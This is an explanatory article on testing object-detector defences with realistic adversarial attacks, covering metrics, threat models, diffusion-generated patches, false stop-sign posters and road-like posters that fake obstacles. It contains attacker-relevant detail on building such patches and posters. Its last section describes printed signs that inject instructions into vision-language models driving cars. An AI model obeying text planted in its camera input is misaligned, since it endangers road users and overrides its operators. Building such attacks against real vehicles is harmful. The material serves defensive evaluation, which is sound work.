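# Testing Defences for Object Detectors with Realistic Attacks in Self-Driving Cars and Medical Imaging

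## Object detectors, and why they need realistic attack tests

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds objects in an image and labels them. It outputs a rectangle around each object, such as a pedestrian, car or traffic sign in a street photograph, or a suspected nodule in a slice of a lung scan. Self-driving cars use detectors to decide whether to brake, and radiology software uses them to point clinicians to possible lesions. As with other neural networks, an attacker can often fool a detector with a change that looks ordinary to people. Engineers have proposed many defences, but testing whether a defence works requires attacking it, and how much the test reveals depends on the attack chosen.

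### Boxes, confidence and average precision

A detection consists of a class, a box and a confidence score. The score is a value, usually between 0 and 1, for how confident the detector is in that prediction (Padilla, Passos and colleagues, *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit*, 2021). Current detectors produce many detections per image. YOLO26, a 2026 model from the widely deployed YOLO family, returns up to 300, each a row of six numbers (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, *Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026). Many of these detections are weak guesses, so whoever deploys a detector sets a confidence threshold and discards everything below it. *AdROD*, a defence for driving detectors, uses a threshold of 0.3 (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Many detectors also put several boxes on the same object. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression then keeps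 the most confident box and deletes its near-duplicates.

Evaluators judge whether a predicted box is in the right place by computing its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. The IoU is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. For example, if the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels. Together the boxes cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. The most common cut-offs are 0.5, which this box passes, and 0.75, which it fails.

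Suppose three pedestrians are in view and the detector outputs four boxes. The evaluator sorts the boxes by confidence and marks each one correct or false at an IoU threshold of 0.5. After each box, the evaluator calculates precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of the three pedestrians found so far.

| Box | Confidence | IoU | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
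|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.80 | 0 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 | yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.30 | no | 2/4 | 2/3 |

Box B surrounds a postbox. Box D touches the third pedestrian but fits too badly to count, so recall never reaches 1. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after one smoothing step: at each level of recall, the evaluator takes the best precision reached at that level or any higher one. Here that means a precision of 1 over the first third of the recall range, 2/3 over the middle third and 0 over the rest:

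$$\text{AP@0.5} = \tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 55.6\%$$

At an IoU of 0.75, box C fails as well, and AP falls to 33.3%. The smoothing rule also affects AP slightly. The PASCAL VOC 2007 competition sampled the curve at 11 evenly spaced points, which would give these boxes an AP of 54.5%.

mAP is the mean of AP over all classes, but the term is also used for a stricter measure. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, researchers average AP over IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95 and call that mAP too, as *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025), in its September 2026 revision, reports 42.3 to 60.4 mAP for the new YOLO27 models. These figures use the stricter measure, so they are not comparable with mAP at 0.5.

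AP can also understate the effect of an attack. Suppose a sticker on the second pedestrian's coat lowers the confidence of box C from 0.70 to 0.20. C drops to the bottom of the list, precision there becomes 2/4, and AP falls only from 55.6% to 50%. But a car that discards every box below 0.3 no longer has any box on that pedestrian, so its recall has halved. AP summarises all confidence levels and does not indicate which threshold to use, whereas a vehicle has to run at one. An evaluator should therefore report misses at the deployed threshold alongside AP.

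### Three losses, and more than three ways to fail

A detector learns by reducing a loss, a number that grows as its outputs depart from the true boxes and labels. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, split the loss of a typical modern detector into three terms. The objectness term covers whether a candidate box contains anything at all:

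$$L_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_i \left[\,o_i \log \hat{o}_i + (1-o_i)\log(1-\hat{o}_i)\,\right]$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if box $i$ really contains an object and 0 if it does not, and $\hat{o}_i$ is the model's estimate. For a box with a pedestrian in it, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.30. The class term works in much the same way, on the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the model assigns to the correct label of each matched object:

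$$L_{\text{cls}} = -\sum_i \log \hat{p}_i$$

The position term compares the four numbers that fix a box (the two coordinates of its centre, its width and its height) with their true values:

$$L_{\text{loc}} = \sum_i \sum_{j\in\{x,y,w,h\}} \text{SmoothL1}\big(b_i^{(j)} - \hat{b}_i^{(j)}\big)$$

SmoothL1 is half the squared error when the error is below 1, and the absolute error minus 0.5 when it is larger.

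An attacker changes the image, but not the model, to corrupt one or more of the detector's objectness scores, class probabilities and box positions. A hiding attack lowers the objectness of the boxes around a pedestrian, for example, so that the detector no longer reports the pedestrian. An appearing attack raises objectness over empty road, so that the detector reports an obstacle that is not there. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes both. An attack on the class probabilities leaves the box in place with the wrong label; *AdvART* (2023) gives the example of a person labelled as a dog. An attack on position shrinks or shifts the box but leaves its label correct.

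An image classifier outputs one label, so an attack on it either succeeds or fails. An attack on a detector can succeed in several ways, so the evaluator has to define success. Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if no box overlaps the object, if the label is wrong, or if the IoU is low, and they leave appearing attacks out of scope. Winter and colleagues include appearing attacks, along with attacks that slow the detector down by flooding non-maximum suppression with phantom boxes. These slowing attacks should be much less effective against YOLO26, whose default mode skips non-maximum suppression. But some runtime software cannot run that mode and falls back to the older one, so the evaluator has to check which mode the product uses.

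*Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) identified objectness as a serious weak point of YOLOv4 that most earlier robustness research had ignored. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) found that patch attacks on driving detectors mostly settled on lowering the highest objectness score in the image, and that few made much use of IoU. But YOLOv8 dropped the objectness score as redundant, as *TACO* (2024) explains, and YOLO26 also outputs only class scores and box coordinates. Attacks on these models have to lower the class score instead, and *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) makes that switch between YOLOv7 and its successors. Attack code written for an objectness score needs a new target before it can test a current detector properly, and evaluators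 can mistake a weak result from a badly adapted attack for evidence of a strong defence.

### From faint noise to patches

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an image or a scene, chosen to make a model err. For years the standard version was the norm-bounded perturbation. The attacker takes an image $x$ with true answer $y$ and adds a change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible, subject to a limit on the size of the change:

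$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The symbol $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon$ is 8, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than 8. Among other norms, $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, and $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

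A patch attack reverses the bargain. It leaves most of the image untouched and allows any change at all inside one region. Wu and colleagues write the attacked image as

$$x_{\text{adv}} = M \odot A(P) + (1-M)\odot x$$

where $P$ is the patch, $A$ is the operation that scales, turns and places it, and $M$ is a mask with the value 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. The sign $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A printed sticker on a stop sign is the usual example.

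Researchers moved towards patches because cameras struggle to capture faint changes spread over a whole image, as Wei, Pu and colleagues explain in their survey, *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022, since updated to 2025). They date the first physical attacks to 2016, when researchers printed out altered images and photographed them. Attacks on face recognition and traffic signs followed within two years. A 2017 patch against image classifiers inspired *DPatch* (2018), which applied the idea to detectors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) catalogues later attacks, including patterns printed on clothing, textures projected onto traffic signs and patches disguised as stains on the road. However, attacks that alter the digital image directly are still by far the most common in the literature, according to Winter and colleagues.

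### The argument for realistic tests

Anyone on a street can put a sticker on a sign, wear a patterned shirt or park a painted van, but hardly anyone can change the image data sent from the camera to the detector. Wu and colleagues' threat model therefore lets the attacker attach patterns to objects, project them or place them nearby, but not touch the image stream or adjust every pixel at will. A defence that resists faint noise over the whole frame has passed a test based on an attack that passers-by cannot carry out.

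Pasting a patch into a stored photograph comes closer to a real attack, but it is still a simulation. *ARMOR* (2026), which studies the detection of cars from above, notes that a pasted patch is sharper than its surroundings and ignores the light in the scene, whereas a printed one is coarser and reflects that light. In its experiment, a printed patch on a car's roof still worked nearly as well as the digital one, lowering an undefended detector's confidence in the car to 0.01. This is a reason not to dismiss digital patches outright, although the result comes from one setting and may not hold for a sign at dusk or in rain.

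A small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change to go unnoticed, as Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) showed in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. This undermines the usual defence of norm limits, which is that people will not notice a small change. When someone slightly rotates or shifts a 32 × 32 pixel photograph, for example, people see the same dog or horse, yet at least 3,010 of the image's 3,072 values change, and at least one moves by 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. This matters in practice because models hardened against $L_\infty$ noise remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts, as *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes.

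A small norm also does not guarantee that a change is invisible. Sharif and colleagues ran online studies with 399 participants, some of whom saw images altered to mislead people as well as models, within norm limits that earlier research had treated as safe. When about 4% of the pixels in pictures of digits were changed, participants had only a 3% chance of naming the digit correctly. The images were thumbnails and the researchers looked for worst cases, so the result does not show that typical norm-bounded noise on a high-resolution street photograph is visible. But evaluators who care about invisibility still have to measure it separately, for instance with a learned measure of visual difference such as LPIPS or by asking people.

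Attackers may not need to make their changes invisible at all. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes indistinguishable from the original, but could not find a compelling one. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can cover it with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down.

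Ordinary accuracy figures do not show how well a detector withstands attack. A test set samples the images that a detector typically meets, while an attacker looks for images that make it fail. Suppose a detector finds 99% of the stop signs in a test set, but one sticker design in a hundred makes it fail. An attacker with access to a similar model may try several hundred designs on it and print the one that works. The detector could then miss a real stop sign, even though it still finds 99% of those in the test set. Gilmer and colleagues observe more generally that a model's odd failures will not necessarily show up in its error on held-out data.

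A sensible test plan includes both toppled stop signs and stickers, and measures how each affects what the car does. One might ask why stickers need testing if toppling a sign takes no expertise and always works. Gilmer and colleagues press this objection, arguing that designers must in any case build cars that cope with missing signs, and that a detector that resists subtle attacks but does worse on ordinary signs is not clearly an improvement. Their argument is stronger against tests that stop at the detector's output than against sticker tests as such, because subtlety helps the attacker. The next road crew will easily spot a fallen sign, while a sticker that passes for graffiti may stay up for weeks and gives its maker an excuse.

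### What norm-bounded tests are good for

Norm-bounded tests are still useful. They are cheap because they run on stored images, with no printing, driving or test track, whereas Nguyen and colleagues call evaluation in the real world "exceptionally costly". They are also repeatable, since two laboratories with the same images, model, limit and attack code can expect close to the same result. Finally, the rule is exact, so anyone can check whether a change stays within $\epsilon$, while no comparable check exists for whether a sticker looks natural.

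By 2018, researchers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported, and Gilmer and colleagues found it disquieting that the field relied so heavily on a metric with that record. The record can also be read as a benefit of exact rules, which left little room for argument and so let critics refute the claims. A claim to resist "realistic" attacks is much harder to refute if it doesn't specify what counts as realistic. Similarly, Winter and colleagues restricted their 2026 benchmark to digital attacks without patches because existing studies used such different datasets, metrics and limits that nobody could compare them.

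*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) strikes about the right balance. It describes the norm-bounded setting as a toy game that is valuable for basic research because it is clear and hard to win, and it states that the game does not model real security. Norm-bounded tests are a good way to compare versions of one defence or catch a broken implementation, but a poor basis for approving a defence in a product. They also don't work as a first filter for every defence. Several of the defences that Wu and colleagues review locate a patch and mask it out, and faint noise over the whole image gives them nothing to locate. Such a defence could fail every norm-bounded test and still be useful against patches in the street.

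### Two settings

How strongly this argument applies depends on where the detector is used. A driving detector has a fraction of a second to process a scene that anyone can alter. Wu and colleagues ran a small YOLO model at 66.9 frames per second on an embedded computer, but an ensemble of ten such models, which is harder to fool, ran at 5.4. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 20 centimetres between frames at the faster rate and 2.6 metres at the slower one. Faster chips reduce this delay. Jocher and colleagues report 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image for YOLO26 on a data-centre graphics card. But a defence that multiplies the computation still leaves less distance for braking, so tests of driving detectors have to measure processing time.

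A medical detector usually works on a stored file, with a clinician looking at the same images. Seconds rarely matter, so slower defences are practical. An attacker who gets into a hospital's network can alter pixel values directly, which makes faint noise over a whole scan a more feasible attack than it is on the road. The norm still doesn't measure how noticeable a change is to a human observer, who in this case is a trained reader searching the image for small anomalies rather than a pedestrian glancing at a sign.

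Results also transfer badly between the two settings because detectors designed for general use tend to perform poorly on medical images unless someone adapts them, as Padilla and colleagues note. They also note that scarce and private data often leave the training and test images noticeably different. Labelling the images takes expert knowledge, which keeps test sets expensive. An evaluator may therefore have to work hard to establish how well a lesion detector performs even before anyone attacks it.

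## Choosing the attackers and attacks to include

After measuring how well a detector performs on ordinary images, evaluators have to write down a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and access to the scene, and what a bystander would notice. They do this before choosing attack software, because readers can't interpret a claim like "our defence stops 90% of attacks" without knowing which attackers the tester had in mind.

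### Writing the specification

An attacker may want to hide an object, create a false one, change a label or slow the detector down. The goal affects who can carry out the attack. To hide a stop sign, someone normally has to put a sticker on it, whereas a false stop sign needs only a surface in the camera's view. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests roadside billboards, the back of a vehicle ahead and a pedestrian's clothing. The goal also affects the harm. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction, while one that reports a 5 km/h limit on a motorway may brake hard in front of other traffic.

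The attacker's knowledge of the model determines which search methods they can use. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, so they can calculate how a small change to each pixel of a sticker would alter the detector's score and adjust the sticker step by step. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but may be able to run the product on chosen images and adjust the sticker by trial and error. If they can't run the product, they have to design the sticker on a substitute model and rely on the attack transferring to the real one. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. For example, they might know that a manufacturer fine-tuned a public YOLO model but not have the resulting weights.

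Researchers define black-box and grey-box attackers differently. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a study of printed signs that give orders to AI-driven vehicles, describes its attacker as black-box, even though the attacker knows the task and the model's written instructions and may see the model's output scores. Others would call this attacker grey-box. Listing exactly what the attacker knows, including whether it knows about the defence, is safer than relying on the label.

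Access means whatever the attacker can change, such as a sticker, a poster, clothing, the light falling on an object or a stored file. The entry should give a size and a location. It may also need a duration, since Burbano and colleagues consider an attacker who uses a removable display and blanks it afterwards to destroy the evidence. Some attackers may have access to the camera itself. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on the camera's optics.

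The entry for bystanders has two parts, which Ma and colleagues measure separately. The first is whether people take the object for the thing the detector reports. A perfect replica of a stop sign would fool every detector, but it would fool drivers too, so it reveals no weakness in the model. The second is whether the object looks like something people would expect to find on a street. People may not take a blue octagon covered in scribbles for a stop sign, but they may still find it out of place there.

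Here is a completed specification for a false stop sign. The poster size, the 30-metre range and the three kinds of light follow Ma and colleagues' tests, and the other entries are examples that a tester would replace.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Appearing attack: the detector reports a stop sign where there is none |
| Success | A stop-sign box on the poster, above the car's own confidence threshold, in at least half of the frames as the car approaches from 30 m to 5 m |
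| Knowledge | Grey-box: the attacker knows that the detector is a fine-tuned YOLO model, has the public version and knows which defence the car uses, but has neither the car's weights nor a way to query it |
| Access | One printed poster, 60 × 60 cm, beside the road or on the back of a van; no contact with real signs, the car or its image data |
| Conditions | Sun, cloud and night; up to 30° from the car's direction of travel |
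| Bystanders | At most one person in four says that the poster is a real stop sign, and most say that it could appear on an ordinary street |
| Out of scope | Replica stop signs and stolen real ones |

For a sticker that hides a real stop sign, the specification would instead limit how much of the sign the sticker may cover and require that people still recognise the sign. For a lung scan, the attacker would have access to the stored file, and the "bystander" would be a radiologist.

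### Searching an image generator for a patch

The simplest way to make a patch is to start from random noise. AdvPatch, a 2019 attack on person detectors, repeatedly pastes a noise pattern onto people in photographs, runs the detector and adjusts the pixels to lower the detector's confidence. Nothing in this process makes the pattern look realistic. The result is often a garish, high-contrast texture that passers-by notice easily, as Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diff-NAT*.

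Yan and colleagues sort the natural-looking alternatives into three groups. Methods in the first group impose a fixed style, such as a cartoon. Those in the second start from a chosen picture and penalise departures from it. Those in the third, which includes most of the recent work they compare, search the outputs of an image generator.

The naturalistic patches of 2021 used a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN contains a generator that turns a list of random numbers, known as a latent vector, into a picture. During training, a second network learns to tell these pictures from real photographs, and the generator improves until its pictures are hard to distinguish. A generator trained on dogs turns almost any latent vector into something like a dog. The attacker leaves the generator as it is and looks for a latent vector $z$ whose picture $G(z)$ also lowers the detector's score:

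$$\min_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,A}\Big[\, s\big(M \odot A(G(z)) + (1-M)\odot x\big)\Big]$$

This is the patch formula from the previous section, with $G(z)$ in place of the freely chosen patch $P$. The score $s$ is the detector's highest confidence that the image contains a person, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many photographs $x$ and placements $A$. Because the attacker adjusts $z$ instead of editing pixels directly, each candidate patch still looks roughly like a dog, as long as $z$ stays close to the values used to train the generator.

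A diffusion model instead makes a picture by starting with noise and removing a little at each step, usually guided by a text prompt. DM-NAP, a 2023 preprint published in 2025, brought diffusion models to this kind of patch. The attacker can calculate how the starting noise affects the finished picture and the detector's score, then adjust the noise to produce pictures that the detector handles badly. However, the prompt fixes the subject, so if it asks for a dog, the search covers only dogs.

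Diff-NAT removes that restriction. It starts with a prompt for a high-quality image of a dog. It then alternates between changing the numerical code for the word "dog", which lets the subject drift away from dogs, and changing the starting noise, which refines a picture of the current subject. Limiting the noise values helps keep the picture realistic.

Yan and colleagues made patches using 614 photographs of people and tested them on 288 others, with six detectors. On YOLOv3, the Diff-NAT patch lowered AP for people to 22.9%, compared with 28.5% for DM-NAP. Diff-NAT was the strongest attack on all six detectors when the patch was made for the detector being tested, but it did not always transfer best to other detectors. A Diff-NAT patch made for YOLOv4-tiny left YOLOv3 with an AP of 49.7%, whereas the corresponding DM-NAP patch left it with 34.7%. A tester with a black-box specification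 should therefore try several methods and not only the newest. All six detectors date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures are better for ranking attacks than for predicting how well a current product would resist them.

The study also shows that a tester could easily underestimate this family of attacks. When the prompt was fixed and only the noise could be adjusted, AP on YOLOv3 ranged from 24.2% for a dog to 60.1% for a field of sunflowers. Picture size mattered just as much. The fixed dog prompt gave an AP of 56.5% at 256 × 256 pixels but 24.2% at 512 × 512, which is close to the result of the full Diff-NAT method at the smaller size. If a defence appears to withstand a diffusion patch, the tester should try other prompts and a higher resolution before concluding that the defence works.

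### Attacks from a prompt alone

The natural denoising diffusion (NDD) attack does not need the search. The attacker asks a text-to-image model for a stop sign without the features people use to recognise one, with prompts such as "blue stop sign" or "square stop sign". Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) found in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* that object detectors often still report a stop sign.

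They changed four features (shape, colour, text and surface pattern) in all 16 combinations, and generated 50 images for each combination with each of three diffusion models. They did the same for fire hydrants and horses. They then ran the pictures through five detectors, including YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, at a confidence threshold of 0.5. They also showed a few of the pictures to 82 participants recruited online and asked whether each picture contained a stop sign. The first three columns of figures below give the share of stop-sign pictures that the detectors reported as stop signs, averaged over the five detectors. The last column gives the share of participants who answered yes for the DeepFloyd IF pictures.

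| Feature changed | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DeepFloyd IF | People (DeepFloyd IF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 74% | 98% | 56% |
| Shape | 86% | 37% | 66% | 19% |
| Colour | 87% | 67% | 88% | 11% |
| Text | 82% | 68% | 88% | 7% |
| Pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% | 25% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% | 8% |

Changing the text produced the widest gap between detectors and people. Detectors found a stop sign in 88% of the DeepFloyd IF pictures, but only 7% of participants agreed. Sato and colleagues conclude that the attack is stealthy to 93% of people. But only 65% of participants said yes to photographs of real stop signs, so part of the 93% reflects how people answered the question in general. The study also did not ask participants whether the pictures looked odd. The 88% and 7% come from different samples, because participants saw only three pictures per prompt, all of which had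 already fooled at least one detector.

The averages also hide large differences between detectors. With only the pattern changed, the 68% for Stable Diffusion 2 is the mean of five results: 48% on YOLOv5, 56% on YOLOv3, 72% on RTMDet, 76% on Faster R-CNN and 90% on DETR. With all four features changed, YOLOv5 classified none of the DALL-E 2 or DeepFloyd IF pictures as stop signs, and 6% of the Stable Diffusion 2 ones.

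Sato and colleagues suspect that diffusion models embed "non-robust features", faint regularities that help a model to predict a label but mean nothing to people. To test this, they trained one image classifier on ordinary pictures and another on pictures processed to suppress such features. Both labelled 93% of the normal generated stop signs correctly. When all four features of the sign had changed, the ordinary classifier still labelled 78% of the images as stop signs, and the second classifier labelled 61%. This fits their explanation, but the gap was only six percentage points for DeepFloyd IF (98% and 92%), and Sato and colleagues say they have not settled the cause.

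Finally, Sato and colleagues printed 11 of the pictures on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and held them in front of a Tesla Model 3. The car's display showed a stop sign for eight of them (73%). Nobody had optimised the pictures against the Tesla, so this is good evidence that the attack can transfer to a commercial system that the attackers know nothing about. But it is weak evidence of how often the attack transfers, because the 11 pictures were a small sample, chosen for their high scores on other detectors, especially YOLOv5. Sato and colleagues also found that the attacks worked less well at other distances, and thought that they might not pose an immediate threat to a fast-moving car.

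### Why another team measured 15.3%

Ma and colleagues tested NDD in 2025 as a baseline for their own attack, DiffSign. They pasted the pictures into photographs of ordinary scenes in 1,000 random arrangements, each time shrinking the picture to between 60 and 150 pixels across and rotating it by up to 15°. NDD's success rate averaged 15.3% over eight detectors, ranging from 1.6% on YOLOv4 to 44.4% on Mask R-CNN.

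The choice of detectors explains only part of the difference. On YOLOv5, which both teams used, Sato and colleagues' altered-text pictures succeeded in 32% to 78% of cases, depending on the image generator, while Ma and colleagues' NDD pictures succeeded in 8.3%. The scene probably matters more. Sato and colleagues gave the detectors whole generated pictures in which the sign was the main subject, whereas in Ma and colleagues' test the sign was a small object in a busy photograph. Ma and colleagues also used the prompts they had written for DiffSign, which may not suit NDD. Neither study isolates these factors, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

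The Tesla figure also differs from both because its 11 pictures were the best from a large collection, while Ma and colleagues averaged over random placements. A picture counted as a success if a stop sign appeared on the display. Ma and colleagues note that commercial systems tend to keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so a few favourable frames may be enough. In effect, 73% is the success rate for an attacker's best pictures from a good position, and 15.3% is the rate for typical pictures at varying sizes.

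A real attacker would choose the most effective pictures, so a test that averages over unselected ones understates the threat. For the poster specification above, a tester could generate several hundred pictures, rank them on a public YOLO model, print the top few, and report the success rate for those and for the whole set. This takes little effort and requires no access to the product.

What is left in the picture also matters. In Ma and colleagues' test, NDD pictures that kept the word "STOP" succeeded 45.8% of the time, but 68% of participants took them for real stop signs, so they do not qualify under the specification's bystander rule. Pictures without the word succeeded 15.3% of the time, and 26% of participants took them for real stop signs.

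DiffSign shows that a prompted picture is a much stronger attack when the attacker can also use a detector. It generates a picture from a prompt, such as a stop sign with a ghost painted on it, and measures YOLOv5's score for a stop sign. It then adjusts the starting noise and the image generator's guidance to raise that score. A second term in the loss rewards pictures that match the harmless part of the prompt (the ghost), which discourages the word "STOP" from reappearing. In the same 1,000 arrangements, DiffSign succeeded 82.7% of the time with the detector's feedback and 0.9% without it.

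When DiffSign's false signs were printed as posters and filmed outdoors, the stop signs worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, while the speed-limit signs worked in more than 96% of frames in all three conditions. The attack also succeeded in 97% of runs past two commercial cars. NDD is therefore suitable for testing defences against unskilled attackers, and a DiffSign-type attack is suitable for testing them against attackers with a substitute model.

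### False obstacles from road-like posters

Signs are flat, and a detector locates them within an image. Many driving systems also use 3D detectors, which take pictures from several cameras and output a box for each vehicle, giving its position in metres relative to the car. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, made these detectors report vehicles that did not exist. Their attack, AdvRoad, uses a poster, 2 metres wide and 4 metres long, that lies flat on the road and looks like part of the surface.

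For AdvRoad, Wang and colleagues photographed roads with a drone and cut out more than 2,000 patches of surface. In the first stage of the attack, they trained a GAN to produce pictures that resemble these patches and also cause a 3D detector to report a vehicle. In the second, they searched the generator's latent vectors for the poster that worked best in a particular scene, as in the naturalistic patches of 2021. They pasted each poster into the scene digitally, using the camera's position and the height of the road to get the perspective right.

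They made 2,000 attempts on each of six detectors, using recorded street scenes from the nuScenes dataset, with the poster 7 to 10 metres from the car. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported a vehicle whose centre was within a set distance of the poster's centre. The distances in the table are these limits, not the distance from the car to the poster. R50 and SwinT are the networks that the detectors use to extract image features.

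| Detector | Photo of a real car, within 2.0 m | AdvRoad, within 2.0 m | 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet-R50 | 30.4% | 62.6% | 55.6% | 42.7% | 23.3% |
| BEVDet-SwinT | 25.7% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 47.6% | 28.8% |
| BEVDet4D-R50 | 45.1% | 49.1% | 42.9% | 32.7% | 17.7% |
| BEVDet4D-SwinT | 23.4% | 39.1% | 35.1% | 27.8% | 15.7% |
| BEVFormer-R50 | 6.3% | 44.5% | 32.7% | 20.7% | 8.2% |
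| BEVFormer-SwinT | 20.9% | 37.3% | 30.6% | 21.0% | 8.9% |

With no poster at all, the rate at 2 metres was at most 1.5%, so chance matches barely affect these results. The photograph of a car, a more revealing control, did almost as well as AdvRoad on BEVDet4D-R50. This detector therefore mistakes a flat picture of a car for a car, and an attacker who didn't mind being noticed would hardly need an optimised poster. Without this control, a tester would attribute the whole 49.1% to the attack's design. The detectors' confidence threshold was only 0.1, and a vehicle with a higher threshold would report fewer false obstacles.

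Wang and colleagues also tested BEVDet on another dataset, KITTI, and found the poster most effective at 9 to 10 metres from the car. Closer in, the camera may not capture the whole poster, and farther away the poster covers too few pixels. At 50 km/h, a car takes about 0.2 seconds to go from 10 metres to 7 metres from the poster, so a test of the whole vehicle is needed to show whether the false obstacle lasts long enough to cause braking.

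Wang and colleagues also printed a poster on banner fabric and tested it with a camera and a detector they had trained for the purpose. It succeeded in 49.4% of 344 attempts in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. Wrinkles and partial covering reduced the rate less, to 40.2% and 43.8%. They attribute this to the pattern resembling the road so closely that small colour errors destroy it, while damage to one part leaves the rest working. They did not test it at night or in rain.

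The attacker's knowledge changed the outcome more than any of this. Without access to the target detector, Wang and colleagues could not tailor a poster to the scene, so they generated 500 posters on a substitute and kept the ten best. Posters from BEVDet-SwinT succeeded 25.5% of the time on BEVDet4D-SwinT, a closely related detector, and 10.5% on BEVDet4D-R50. The lowest rate for any pair of detectors was 2.4%. The same attack could therefore be reported as succeeding 60% of the time or as a negligible threat, and both reports would be accurate for their stated attacker.

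### What a natural appearance costs

Natural-looking attacks tend to be weaker than unrestricted ones. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search space. If $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of patches that look natural and $L(P)$ measures how badly patch $P$ disrupts the detector, then

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{N}} L(P) \;\le\; \max_{P} L(P)$$

because every natural patch is also a candidate in the unrestricted search. The narrower the set, the more an attacker is likely to lose. A generator that draws only dogs offers fewer options than one that can draw anything, which is why Diff-NAT lets the subject change. The inequality applies to the best possible patches, though, and no real search finds those. A clever search among natural pictures can still beat a poor search among all of them.

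Yan and colleagues' results tables compare only natural-looking patches, so they don't show how much success an attack loses by looking natural. AdvRoad offers a cleaner comparison. On BEVDet-R50, its road-like poster succeeded in 62.6% of attempts. When Wang and colleagues removed the requirement to resemble a road but kept the generator otherwise the same, the rate rose to 80.3%. AdvPoster, an earlier attack that adjusts pixels directly, reached 91.0%. So the natural look lowered the success rate by about 18 percentage points, and using a generator instead of adjusting pixels directly lowered it by another 11. The three attacks ranked in the same order on the other five detectors.

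A comparison of patches on everyday photographs gives a similar result. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, pasted patches onto objects in COCO images and averaged mAP over three detectors. The unrestricted AdvPatch lowered mAP to 32.1% and a naturalistic patch, NPAP, lowered it to 42.7%. A plain white square, which only covers part of the object, left it at 50.5%. NPAP therefore lowered mAP by 7.8 points more than the white square did, less than half of AdvPatch's 18.4. The comparison is not entirely fair, because AdvPatch was made using a YOLOv5 model, one of the three tested, and NPAP using a YOLOv4 model.

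A test suite needs both unrestricted and natural-looking patches, because many defences look for the strange textures that unrestricted patches contain, and a natural-looking patch may escape them. AdvRoad, the natural-looking attack, was weaker than the unrestricted AdvPoster until Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their detectors on the posters. AdvPoster's success rate then fell below 2%, while AdvRoad still worked in roughly 20% of attempts. The suite also needs a blank or ordinary picture of the same size, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering something up.

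### Signs that give orders

Some driving systems now pass camera images to a vision-language model, which answers questions about the scene and can recommend what the vehicle should do. Because the model can read text in the images, an attacker may be able to give it instructions on a printed sign. Burbano and colleagues' CHAI attack searches for the wording and colours that work best. It tries each candidate on several images of a scene because the attacker cannot know exactly which frame the vehicle will capture.

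The attack was tested on DriveLM, a driving system that prompts a model with a series of questions about six camera images before choosing an action. When DriveLM used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, a sign produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.9% of images that the search had not used, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, the sign produced that action in 51.3% of images, but the model output the same action 33.1% of the time without any attack, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

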